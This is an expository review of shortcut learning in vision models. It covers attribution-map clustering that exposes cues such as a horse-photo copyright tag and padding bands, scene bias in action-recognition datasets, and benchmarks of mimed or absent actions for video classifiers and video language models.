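The fourth step uses spectral clustering. Let W be a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal matrix that holds the number of links each map has. The method computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups of maps.

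For example, four maps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Adding one link that joins the pairs into a chain changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one is now zero, but the second is still small and a larger jump follows it, which suggests two loosely connected groups. Groups of real maps are rarely completely separate, so researchers look for these jumps, called eigengaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L that allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

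The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector maps of horses had clear gaps after the third and fourth, and the researchers identified four strategies. The classifier recognised some pictures by the horse and rider, and others by wooden hurdles and similar features of riding competitions. The copyright tag accounted for the other two groups, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures, so the number of groups can exceed the number of cues a model uses. The tag probably formed two groups because it ends up in different places when pictures of different shapes are fitted to the same grid.

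The researchers also clustered the photographs themselves. The resulting groups reflected colour and composition and did not single out the tag. The network's maps for horses formed essentially one group.

Both models had higher recall on pictures with hurdles, but their maps suggest that only the Fisher vector model used the hurdles. Its maps marked the hurdles, while the network's maps marked the horse and the rider's knees. These pictures may have been easier for the network because they often showed a horse from the front in mid-jump. Erasing the hurdles from the pictures would test more directly whether each model used them.

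SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded each landscape-format photograph above and below by repeating its edge pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth blue bands. In one small group of aeroplane pictures, the network's maps were bright along these bands. The researchers had previously inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed the pattern. The test score could not reveal it either, because they had padded the test pictures in the same way.

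They tested the finding by making the pictures square in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most and plain sky blue least, with random plain colours in between. On pictures without aeroplanes, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score, and bands at the top and bottom had more effect than those at the sides. These results add to the maps by indicating that the smoothness of the bands mattered and that their colour contributed. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves.

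SpRAy depends on differences between maps. If every horse picture had carried the tag in the same place, the maps would probably have formed a single group, and the grouping would not have revealed the tag.

SpRAy can also compare different explanations of one picture. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Bykov, Höhne and colleagues sampled many versions of a network with slightly different weights and computed each version's map for the same picture of trousers. They then used SpRAy to sort the maps into seven groups with different patterns.

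### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues found a shortcut that is harder to remove from a picture than a copyright tag. They fine-tuned VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on held-out pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in a later test.

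The Grad-CAM maps were brightest on people's faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Men appeared in 78% of the search results for doctors, and women in 93% of those for nurses. A rule that labeled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on 85.5% of such pictures if there were equally many of each occupation, but on only half of a test set in which each occupation had as many men as women. The 250 results for "nurse" would have included fewer than 20 men, so the network had few examples that contradicted the rule.

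Selvaraju and colleagues then added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the number of pictures per occupation the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% on what they call "a more balanced test set". They do not make clear whether the earlier 82% came from the same test set, so a different test set may explain part of the gain.

The maps changed as well. In one picture, both networks correctly recognised a nurse, but the original network's map marked the face and the retrained network's map marked the short sleeves. In pictures of doctors that the original network had mistaken for nurses, the retrained network's maps marked the white coat and the stethoscope. These are better evidence of someone's job than gender is, but nurses use stethoscopes too, so the retrained network may have replaced one shortcut with a more dependable one.

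Turning such maps into a measure of bias is difficult. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) describes several attempts to do so on a doctor-nurse dataset by counting the maps that appeared to show bias. One measure greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased model when the maps were imperfect.

### Evidence beyond the maps

For the horse pictures, the map alone was almost enough to identify the cue, because the bright corner contained little except the tag. A face shows age and expression as well as gender, so the conclusion that the network used gender also depends on its errors and on the proportions of men and women in the search results. The researchers had to examine the pictures to find both.

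The interventions also provide different evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited a picture and gave it to the same classifier, so any change in the prediction came from the edit. Selvaraju and colleagues changed the training set and compared two networks. Training on a more balanced set of pictures led to a different network, but the new pictures may have differed from the old ones in other ways, such as the clothes people wore. Changing the face and hair in a picture while leaving the uniform alone would have tested the original network more directly.

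Retraining may fix the classifier, whereas cutting the tag out of a test picture does not change it. For cases like the horse pictures, Bach and colleagues recommend choosing another model or extending the dataset until the unwanted cue no longer helps.

Sometimes a map is the only evidence researchers have. Selvaraju and colleagues also examined models that answer questions about pictures. One model answered "Tennis ball" to the question "What is the person hitting?", but its map did not mark the ball. The researchers concluded that the answer came from the context. They could have tested this by removing the ball from the picture and asking again.

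A model's design can also help researchers interpret a map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) applies LRP to a Fisher vector classifier for the actions in HMDB51. In a clip that the classifier correctly labelled "sit-up", most of the relevance lay around the person's upper body, and relevance was higher in frames where the person was moving up or down. The classifier used only motion vectors, which record how blocks of the picture shift between frames, so it could not have recognised an exercise mat by its colour.

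## Actions recognised from the scene with the person removed

Most action recognition networks receive the colours of a clip as well as its motion, so they can use a court or a swimming pool as a cue. In *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) measured how well one such network recognised actions from little more than the background. They blacked out the middle of every frame in test clips from UCF101 and left the edges unchanged. They also tested the network with only the middle visible.

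The network that He and colleagues used had two streams. The spatial stream classified colour frames, and the temporal stream classified optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. The network then combined their scores. It had learned from ordinary clips, and the researchers did not retrain it on the altered ones.

| Visible part of the frame | Spatial stream | Temporal stream | Both streams |
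|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 74.86% | 80.33% | 84.30% |
| Middle only | 51.26% | 40.50% | 56.91% |
| Edges only | 45.33% | 26.80% | 47.42% |

With the middle of each frame removed, the network still classified 47.42% of the clips correctly, compared with 56.91% from the middle alone and about 1% for guessing among the 101 actions. Most of the accuracy without the middle came from appearance. The temporal stream, which was more accurate than the spatial stream on whole frames, reached only 26.80% on the edges, and adding it to the spatial stream raised accuracy by about two points.

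The mask covered the same central area in every clip, wherever the person was, so it could leave an arm or a bystander visible and could also hide a racket, a piano or much of the room. He and colleagues checked how well it hid people and counted 1,114 of the 3,783 test clips (29.45%) as "partial" images without a human, which presumably means that part of a person was still visible. They report finding no "complete" images without a human but show examples labelled that way, so the result of the check is unclear.

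If the presumed meaning is right, visible body parts cannot explain the whole result. The network classified about 1,794 clips correctly from the edges. Even if these included all 1,114 clips in which a person was partly visible, it would still have classified about 680 of the other 2,669 correctly, or 25%.

The unfamiliar black area probably lowered the scores in both altered conditions, as the grey square can in occlusion tests. A network trained on masked clips can learn to get more information from the surroundings. Naver Labs Europe's *Towards understanding human actions out of context with the Mimetics dataset* reports 65% accuracy on Kinetics for a network retrained with the people masked out.

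These results show that the surroundings are often enough for a correct answer, but not that the network depended on them when it saw the whole frame, because it might also have recognised the same clips from the person. Showing only the middle of the frame tests this dependence more directly. Accuracy fell by 27 points without the edges, so the network probably did need them for many clips, although the unfamiliar black area may again explain some of the loss.

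### Measuring scene bias

How far a network can get on the scene depends on the dataset. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, proposed a way to measure this. They took a network trained to recognise 365 types of scene, such as kitchens and football fields, and left its weights unchanged. For each frame of an action clip, it produced a list of 2,048 numbers describing the picture. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the action from these numbers. If M is the accuracy of this classifier and C is the accuracy of guessing, the scene bias of the dataset is:

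scene bias = ln(M ÷ C)

Choi and colleagues report 59.7% accuracy on UCF101 with scene features and 1.0% with guessing, so the scene bias is ln(59.7 ÷ 1.0) = 4.09. The bias would be ln(1) = 0 if scene features did no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues measured several datasets, including Diving48, which they built to have little scene bias. It has 18,404 clips of 48 types of competitive dive. Every clip shows much the same board, pool and spectators, and the dives differ in the take-off, the somersaults, the twists and the position in flight. Some pairs differ only in the number of somersaults. The last column of the table follows from the bias and the chance accuracy, except for UCF101.

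| Dataset | Actions | Chance accuracy | Scene bias | Accuracy from scene features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 101 | 1.0% | 4.09 | 59.7% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 0.25% | 3.96 | about 13% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 2.0% | 2.92 | about 37% |
| KTH | 6 | 17% | 1.39 | about 68% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 2.1% | 1.26 | about 7% |

The measure compares accuracy with guessing, so it partly reflects the number of actions. Scene features are right on about 60% of UCF101 clips and 13% of Kinetics clips, but the two datasets have almost the same bias because a random guess is a quarter as likely to be right on Kinetics. The highest possible value also rises with the number of actions, from ln(6) = 1.79 for six equally common actions to ln(48) = 3.87 for 48. HMDB51 and Diving48 are the fairest pair to compare because they have nearly the same number of actions, and scene features are about five times as accurate on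 HMDB51.

The name "scene bias" is also slightly misleading, because the scene network received whole frames with the people still in them. Scene features reached about 68% on KTH, an early dataset of six actions filmed with little variation in the background, so they probably carried some information about the person's pose. Li and colleagues also measured object bias and people bias with networks trained on other labels, and the three values were similar within each dataset. On UCF101, for example, object bias was 4.33 and people bias 4.23. Scene bias is therefore a rough measure of how well actions can be recognised from still frames, and is less good at isolating the contribution of the place.

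### Training a network to ignore the scene

Choi and colleagues tried to keep a network from learning the scene. They trained a convolutional video network on about 80,000 clips from a subset of Kinetics, once with only the ordinary loss and once with two additional losses. A loss is a quantity that training reduces, and the ordinary loss here measures errors in naming the action.

The scene adversarial loss works against scene information in the network's features. A second, smaller classifier receives these features and learns to predict the type of scene. Training adjusts the two parts in opposite directions:

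- the scene classifier's weights change so as to reduce its errors;
- the video network's weights change so as to reduce errors about the action and increase the scene classifier's errors.

Training the video network minimises (action error − 0.5 × scene error). If features that reveal the scene don't otherwise help predict the action, dropping them lowers this value. Kinetics has no scene labels, so a scene recognition network supplied them. Choi and colleagues kept its probabilities for all the scene types instead of only its best guess, because they considered many of the types nearly the same.

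The human mask confusion loss uses clips without visible people. A detector finds the people in each frame, and a patch of the frame's average colour covers the box around each of them. On these clips, training pushes the network towards uncertainty, which it measures by the entropy of the predicted probabilities p:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With 200 possible actions, the entropy of the network's prediction is 0 when one action has a probability of 100%. It reaches its maximum of ln(200), or about 5.3, when every action has a probability of 0.5%. If the network still confidently predicts "swimming" after the swimmer is removed, the entropy is low, and training changes the network's weights to increase the entropy.

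Choi and colleagues tested whether scene information had been removed from the features by measuring how accurately a classifier could predict the scene from them. Accuracy was 29.7% after ordinary training and 2.9% with the added losses. Some scene information remained, since guessing would give only 0.3%, about a tenth of the lower figure. The scene labels came from another network, so these figures measure agreement with that network. A new classifier trained on the finished features might recover more scene information than one the features had been trained against.

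Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned (continued training) both versions of the network on the clips and labels of three other datasets.

| Dataset | Scene bias | Ordinary training | With added losses | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 4.09 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| HMDB51 | 2.92 | 53.6% | 56.7% | 3.1 | 5.8% |
| Diving48 | 1.26 | 18.0% | 20.5% | 2.5 | 13.9% |

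Each loss helped on its own on HMDB51, where accuracy was 56.2% with only the scene adversarial loss and 55.1% with only the human mask confusion loss. The network also got slightly better at finding when actions happen in long videos, and similar training made a different network better at finding where in the frame they happen.

The relative gain was larger on datasets with less scene bias (correlation −0.896, p = 0.006). Choi and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes a network rely on scenes, which does little harm on a dataset like UCF101 but hurts performance on one where scenes do not help.

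That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than its size suggests. It rests on seven points, one for each standard split of the datasets into training and test clips. Three are from UCF101, three from HMDB51 and one from Diving48. Splits of the same dataset reuse the same clips, so there are only three independent cases. The result also depends on dividing each gain by the original accuracy, which favours Diving48 because its original accuracy was so low. In percentage points, accuracy rose more on HMDB51 than on Diving48, even though HMDB51 has the higher scene bias.

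The improvements could have more than one cause, because extra losses can make it harder for a network to memorise the training clips whether or not they remove a shortcut. Choi and colleagues could have tested this by adding a similar loss for a property unrelated to scenes and comparing the results.

### The maps of the untreated network

Choi and colleagues also used CAM to compare the two versions on clips from HMDB51 and UCF101, drawing each map over the clip's middle frame. In their examples, the ordinary network misclassifies the action and its map is bright on the surroundings, while the network trained with the added losses classifies the action correctly and its map is bright on the person.

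The maps therefore illustrate how scenes may cause errors. They do not show correct predictions made from the wrong evidence, which Choi and colleagues warn about at the start of their paper. To show that, a map would have to mark the court or the pool in a clip that the ordinary network classified correctly. Masking provides better evidence about correct answers, since He and colleagues' network classified nearly half the actions correctly with the middle of the frame hidden.

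Choi and colleagues write that the network was wrong because it focused on the scene, but they did not change the bright region to see whether the answer changed. Covering the baseball field behind a singer, for instance, would show whether the field had led the network to answer "playing baseball". The bright patches on people also do not show that the treated network used the people's movement.

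### The scene as legitimate evidence

A serious objection to calling any of this a fault is that scenes do indicate actions, so a recogniser that ignores them throws away useful information. *Actions in Context* (2009) used film scripts to learn which scenes go with which actions, such as kitchens with eating, and recognising actions and scenes together improved results on both. He and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which adding information about objects to motion features raised accuracy by 3.9 points on UCF101 but by only 0.5 points on KTH, where there was less context. Li and colleagues, who introduced the bias measure, accept the point and write that "there is nothing intrinsically wrong about biases".

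Probability theory supports the objection up to a point. Suppose that tennis and dancing are equally common, and that 95% of tennis clips and 5% of dancing clips show a court. A court then favours tennis by 19 to 1. If the person is far away and the visible movement favours tennis by only 2 to 1, the movement and the court together favour it by 38 to 1, assuming that movement and setting are independent once the action is known. Ignoring the court would be a mistake in this case. But if the clip clearly shows someone dancing, and the movement favours dancing by 1,000 to 1, the court only reduces this to about 53 to 1, and "dancing" is still the right answer.

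A good recogniser would use the scene but let clear movement override it. Its estimates of how likely each action is in a given scene would also need to match the place where it is used. In a sports centre that holds dance classes on its court, for example, the court may not make sport more likely than dancing.

People also seem to use the scene to recognise actions. In *What's she doing in the kitchen?*, Wurm and Schubotz (2016) filmed 30 actions, such as hammering and cracking an egg, in a kitchen, an office, a workshop and a plain white setting. They pixelated the hands and objects so that viewers could see only coarse arm and hand movements. The 44 participants in the analysis named 54% of the actions correctly in a suitable room, 44% in an unsuitable room and 43% in the white setting. A suitable room raised accuracy by about ten points over the white setting, and an unsuitable one did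 not lower it.

People did take longer to recognise an action in an unsuitable room, about 2.57 seconds compared with 2.44 seconds in the white setting. This result rests on fewer responses, since only 18% of trials had a correct answer before the clip ended. In an earlier experiment with clearly visible actions, Wurm and Schubotz also found a delay but no benefit from a suitable room, perhaps because the actions were already easy to recognise.

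The objection weakens the case against networks that use scenes, but the test score is still not a reliable measure of how well they recognise movement. "Playing piano" is the only action in UCF101 with a piano in it, so a piano detector is enough to identify it. Li and colleagues worry that a collection of such detectors might solve a whole dataset, which could lead researchers to conclude that recognising actions is just recognising objects.

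The objection does count against Choi and colleagues' second loss, which penalises every confident answer about a masked clip, even though an empty pool with splashing water is fair evidence of swimming. Choi later co-wrote *DEVIAS* (Bae, Ahn and colleagues, 2023), which argues that removing the scene can discard valuable context. Its network learns one set of features for the action and another for the scene. The two sets compete for different parts of the clip, and an extra training task makes the action features predict the person's outline. Users can then decide how much weight to give each set.

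After training on UCF101, DEVIAS scored slightly lower than an ordinary network on the usual test (90.1% against 92.9%) but much higher on artificial clips with swapped backgrounds (39.4% against 16.7%). The benefit was much smaller on real clips. Bae and colleagues used a dataset labelled for both actions and scenes and kept some combinations out of training, such as walking a dog in a snowfield when the training clips showed it on grass. The ordinary network scored 82.5% on familiar combinations and 34.9% on unfamiliar ones, while DEVIAS scored 83.5% and 36.2%.

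Reliance on scenes may explain only part of the large drop on unfamiliar combinations. A network trained only to recognise scenes also fell, from 97.0% to 45.4%, on the same clips. Either it had learned to use actions as a cue to the scene, or the unfamiliar combinations were harder in other ways, for example because they included rarer actions and places.

### People and networks on the same clips

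If using the scene is reasonable, it is more useful to ask whether a network can also recognise the action from the person alone. Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025), in *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, compared people and networks on this, using clips of single people from the HAA500 dataset. They made two altered versions of each clip. One showed only the body on a black background. The other showed only the background, with the gap left by the body filled in by software.

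They removed the person more carefully than He and colleagues had. A person-shaped hole would reveal the pose, so they combined the person's outlines from every frame of a clip, enlarged the result and filled in that same region in every frame. The filled region therefore did not move or follow the body's shape at any one moment.

Twenty-eight people watched 50 clips in all three versions and each time chose from five actions, one of which was correct. The networks' scores in the table are based on the same five choices, so random guessing would score 20%.

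| | Full clip | Body only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.43% | 93.93% | 76.29% |
| Ordinary network | 52.50% | 20.00% | 40.00% |
| Ordinary network with optical flow | 57.50% | 22.50% | 47.50% |
| Two-stream network | 66.25% | 62.50% | 42.50% |
| Two-stream network with optical flow | 75.00% | 73.75% | 38.75% |

People did well from the background alone, which supports the view that scenes are informative, but they did better from the body alone. The ordinary network had the opposite pattern. It kept much of its accuracy when the body was missing and fell to chance when the background was. (Aglinskas and Anzellotti give its score on full clips as 57% in their text and 52.50% in their results table.)

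The two-stream network processed the body and the background separately. Its training loss was the sum of three errors, one for each stream alone and one for their combined answer, so the body stream still had to learn to name the action in a training clip even when the background was enough to identify it. This network did much better than the ordinary network from the body alone, and it also did better on full clips. The improvement on full clips suggests that the ordinary network had missed useful evidence from the body.

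The experiment's design exaggerates some of these contrasts. The ordinary network was never trained on images of bodies against a black background, whereas the two-stream network was, so the ordinary network's 20% may partly reflect unfamiliar input. The background-only clips, with their filled-in gaps, looked more like normal video. People saw the background-only clips first, then the bodies and finally the full clips, so they may have remembered some actions or improved at the task by the time they saw the bodies. The wrong answers were also chosen at random, which makes a background more helpful than it would be if all five actions usually happened in the same place.

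The networks were also weak. Choosing among all 121 actions in the training set, the ordinary network classified only 5.21% of full frames correctly, and the best two-stream network 24.9%. The comparison shows how training on whole frames can lead a network to neglect the body, but it gives little evidence of how strongly more accurate networks do so. In its summary, *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) reports that newer models also tend strongly to rely on backgrounds, including video language models, which take in video and answer in text.

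In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) used a stronger network and 36 kitchen clips filmed from the point of view of the person acting. They cropped each clip towards its four corners and kept cropping the results as long as at least half the viewers could still name the action. They then compared the smallest recognisable crops with the slightly smaller ones that most viewers failed to recognise.

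Between these two sizes, people's accuracy fell by 31 to 43 points, depending on the action. The network's confidence in the right answer fell by less than 6 points for 10 of the 14 actions and rose slightly for two others. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues found that people depended on a few details, especially the hands and the object they were handling, while the network relied more on other objects in the kitchen.

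Part of this difference comes from the method, since the researchers chose the smaller crops because people failed on them. The network's confidence was also often low already on the smallest recognisable crops. For "put", it was about 0.15 or lower on roughly 41% of them, so it could not fall much further. A fairer test would also start from crops that the network recognised confidently, shrink them until it failed, and then show those crops to people.

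## Mimed actions and missing objects

Covering the person in a video shows how well a network can recognize an action from the surroundings alone. Mime can be used for the opposite test, since someone playing an imaginary violin makes the movements with no violin present. Weinzaepfel and Rogez ran both tests on networks trained on Kinetics-400.

### Masking people in Kinetics

They ran a person detector over every frame and linked its detections into "tubes", boxes that follow each person through the clip. In one version of the clips, they filled the tubes with grey to remove the people. In another, they filled everything outside the tubes, which removed most of the surroundings. They then trained the same type of convolutional video network on the original clips and on each altered version, and tested each network on all three.

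| Training clips | Tested on ordinary clips | Tested with people masked | Tested with surroundings masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| People masked | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Surroundings masked | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

When people were masked, the network trained on ordinary clips still identified the correct action out of 400 in 38.7% of clips. A network trained only on masked clips came within 8.8 percentage points of the first network when both were tested on ordinary clips. It did better on some actions where a large object or the setting indicates the action, such as "driving tractor" (76.6% against 68.1%) and "playing basketball" (74% against 66%). However, each action has only about 50 validation clips, so a gain of eight points is four clips, and some of the largest gains among 400 actions will be due to chance.

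The masks were imperfect. The detector found nobody in 15.3% of Kinetics clips, typically because only a head or a hand was visible. If those clips stayed in the experiment, the "people masked" network saw some hands and faces. Those clips cannot explain the whole result, because even if the ordinary network got all of them right, it would still have recognised about 28% of the clips in which the masks worked. The grey boxes also move with the people, so they show roughly where someone is and how fast they are going. In the last column, the boxes around people include some surroundings, such as the snow around a skier, so the 65.3% does not measure recognition from the body alone.

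### Results on mimed actions

For the second test, Weinzaepfel and Rogez built Mimetics, a set of 713 YouTube clips in which people mime 50 of the Kinetics actions. They found the clips by searching for words such as "miming", "imaginary" and "invisible" in several languages, and by watching hours of video. The clips show mime artists on stage or in the street, party games, and footballers celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl. The set is only for testing, so the networks were trained on ordinary Kinetics clips.

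The main comparison was between three networks with different inputs:

- The colour network receives ordinary video frames.
- The flow network receives only optical flow, the estimated movement between frames. A piano that stands still in front of a fixed camera leaves almost no trace in it.
- The pose network, SIP-Net, receives features from another network that had learned to estimate the positions of people's joints. It combines these features over 32 frames.

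Weinzaepfel and Rogez also labelled each clip by whether it showed an object or a scene that gave a clue to the action. The third column of the table is derived from their results for all clips and for clips with neither kind of clue.

| Network | All 713 clips (averaged over actions) | 129 clips with a relevant object or scene | 584 clips with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8.6% | about 26% | 4.5% |
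| Optical flow | 11.8% | about 27% | 8.0% |
| Pose | 14.2% | about 22% | 12.7% |

On ordinary Kinetics clips, the colour network scored 74.5% and the pose network 32.8%, so anyone choosing between them by held-out accuracy would pick the colour network, which does worse on mimes. The colour network's accuracy was almost six times as high when a relevant object or scene was visible as when neither was. The pose network also did better on clips with a visible object or scene, but by a smaller factor. People may move more naturally when they have a real prop or are in the usual place, so the missing objects and scenes probably account for only part of the colour network's drop.

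More training data helped a little. A different colour network, pretrained on 65 million social media videos and then trained on Kinetics, reached 11.3% on Mimetics, still below the flow and pose networks.

### Objects on the attribution maps

Weinzaepfel and Rogez drew CAM heat maps for four ordinary Kinetics clips to find out what the colour network relied on. For "playing guitar" and "archery", the guitar and the bow were brighter than the person. For "brushing teeth" and "smoking", the bright area covered the hands and face. They concluded that the network learns to recognise large objects when an action involves them, and attends to the person when the object is small or hidden by a hand.

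Four coarse maps are weak evidence that the network relies on large objects. A guitarist's hands lie on the guitar, and a toothbrush lies between the hand and the face, so each bright area contains both the object and part of the person. Weinzaepfel and Rogez therefore tested the network on mimed actions. If it relies on large objects, it should do worse on mimes of actions that normally involve them.

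| Actions | Clips | Colour | Optical flow | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No object or a small one (19 actions) | 268 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| Large object (31 actions) | 445 | 6.7% | 11.0% | 17.5% |

The colour network did worse on actions with large objects, as predicted, but the pose network did better on them, so these mimes are probably not just harder to recognise. On mimed archery, for example, the pose network was right on 36.8% of clips and the colour network on none.

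However, the colour network's accuracy differs little between the two groups. It got 30 clips right in each, and six of the 30 in the small-object group show people brushing their teeth. Without that action, its accuracy on the group would be 9.5%. The pose network captures little detail in the hands and face, which matter for actions such as smoking, and this widens the contrast. The comparison is also between different actions, so it is less direct than erasing the guitar from a clip and running the same network again.

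In one clip, someone pretends to play the piano on a cloth-covered console table that looks like a massage table. The colour network predicted "massage back", while the flow network predicted "playing piano". Weinzaepfel and Rogez suggest that a piano and a covered table look much the same in optical flow. The colour network's error is consistent with relying on the table, but nobody tested this by changing the cloth.

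### Other reasons for the low scores

Even the pose network, which does not represent pianos or guitars directly, failed to recognize about 86% of the mimes, so something besides missing objects must make these clips hard.

The pose network scored 17.8% on clips of ordinary people but only 5.4% on clips of mime artists, barely above the colour network's 4.9%. Exaggeration is one likely cause of the drop. A mime artist pretending to read a newspaper moves their head far more than a real reader does, to help the audience understand. The movements in the training clips may therefore not prepare a network well for stage mime, whatever cues it uses.

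The labels are also very specific. Kinetics has separate actions for eating different foods, and these are hard to tell apart when there is no food. The pose network's five highest-scoring answers included the right one for 32.0% of clips, more than twice its accuracy with a single answer. Training it on only the 50 actions in Mimetics raised its accuracy from 14.2% to 25.1%. Part of that gain comes from having fewer wrong answers to choose from, since random guessing would be right 2% of the time instead of 0.25%. Merging similar actions into broader ones, without retraining, raised the scores only slightly and did not change the overall conclusion.

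The format of the answer can matter more than the choice of network. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou and colleagues tested a colour network called Slow-Only on Mimetics. It scored 6.3% when choosing among all 400 Kinetics actions and 57.6% when choosing among five. InternVL3-78B, a video language model, scored 66.6% with five answers, only nine points above Slow-Only under the same conditions, though it looks far better next to the older colour network's 8.6%.

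Zhou and colleagues also trained Slow-Only on clips of 50 actions with everything except the people cut out. This raised its accuracy on Mimetics only from 6.9% to 9.5%, though it also helped on synthetic clips with swapped backgrounds. Its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%, so cutting out the background did not make it good at recognising actions from movement.

The low scores on Mimetics therefore have more than one cause, so the gap between clips with and without a relevant object or scene is better evidence of a shortcut than the 8.6% score.

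### Animated mimes with different backgrounds

Mimetics clips differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the surroundings. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with animation. Two actors in motion capture suits mimed actions such as swimming, archery and playing the violin, and software transferred their movements to a 3D character. The resulting benchmark, MIME, has 86 mimed performances of 47 actions. Each comes in ten versions with different characters, camera angles and backgrounds, so a basketball shot can take place against a plain background, on a court or in a living room while the movement stays the same.

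Cho and colleagues tested six video language models, including two sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL. The models and sixty people either chose from four answers or named the action in their own words. The first three columns of results show accuracy when choosing from four answers, where guessing would score 25%.

| | Plain background | Matching background | Mismatched background | Plain background, own words |
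|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL (3B) | 34.9% | 61.6% | 27.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (7B) | 39.5% | 68.6% | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Phi 3.5 | 29.1% | 73.3% | 31.4% | 2.3% |
| InternVL 2.5 (8B) | 31.4% | 57.0% | 22.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% | 19.8% |
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 89.5% |

The same models almost always chose the right answer for 47 clips of real people doing the same actions with the usual objects and surroundings. People did equally well on both sets. The real clips differ from the animations in more than their objects, and some may have been in the models' training data, so this comparison cannot establish why the models did worse on the animations.

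A matching background raised accuracy by 16 to 44 points, depending on the model, and a mismatched one lowered it for five of the six models. People's scores hardly changed. Because changing the background is a proper intervention, these results clearly show that the models used the background when it was there. The gain does not show that they understood the animated figure any better, since a picture of a basketball court is enough to pick "basketball shot" from four answers.

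Unfamiliar animation may therefore still explain some of the low scores on plain backgrounds. To investigate this, Cho and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to describe the movements before naming the action. With a plain background, its description was completely wrong for 16% of clips and partly right for another 54%. In 13%, the description was right but the model named the wrong action. With mismatched backgrounds, the scenery misled it in 24% of its answers. For example, it mistook someone climbing in front of a concert hall for a conductor. A model's written description may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these errors suggest that the models often fail to recognize the movement even without a misleading background.

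Some of the difficulty may also come from how unusual the task is. When GPT-4o Mini chose from four answers, three solved examples raised its accuracy on the remaining clips from 41.9% to 74.4%. The examples did not help when the model had to name the action itself, and its accuracy went from 11.6% to 9.3%.

### Newer models

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published MIME scores for models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models still do worse than people on the benchmark.

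Models showed similar weaknesses in two other tests. *MimeQA* (2025) contains 806 questions about mime videos from YouTube. Video language models generally answered 20–30% correctly, compared with 86% for people. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) shows actions only as dots at a person's joints, without objects, scenery or the body's surface. People readily recognise movement in such displays, but the models did consistently poorly.

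The most recent evidence comes from *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on ordinary film clips with questions about which person is doing what, and when. On the questions that people also answered, people scored 91.0%, GPT-5.2 scored 67.6%, Qwen3.5-27B scored 65.9% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 44.6%. In one type of question, coloured boxes mark two people in the same clip, and the model has to identify what one of them is doing. The other person's action is among the wrong answers. Both people share the same surroundings, so recognising the place is not enough. Most models chose the other person's action more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers.

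These results show that a model can recognise an action somewhere in a scene without connecting it to the right person. The clips still contain the usual objects, so the results don't show how the newer models would perform on mimes.

### Objects without the action

One could reasonably object to mime as a test because someone miming a guitar solo is not playing a guitar, so a network that withholds the label "playing guitar" is arguably right. Weinzaepfel and Rogez accept that an ideal system would recognise both the action and that it is mimed. The networks they tested could not give that answer because they had to choose one of the 400 Kinetics actions.

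The reverse test avoids this objection. If a piano is present and nobody is playing it, "playing piano" is wrong on any reading of the label. In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) collected 3,549 test clips in which an action from UCF101 is missing. Some show only the usual objects and setting, such as a person near a piano. Others show a different activity in the same setting, such as players dribbling and passing on a basketball court without dunking. For each clip, a model chose from 11 answers, including the missing action and "None". Another 675 clips showed the actions happening.

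| Model | Action present | Action absent |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 96.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.6% | 45.7% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 97.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 90.1% | 21.5% |

VideoLLaMA3-7B scored highest on clips without the action, and most models scored between 20% and 35%. People correctly judged the action absent in 86.6% of cases, but they only had to decide whether one action was happening, which is easier than choosing from 11 answers as the models did.

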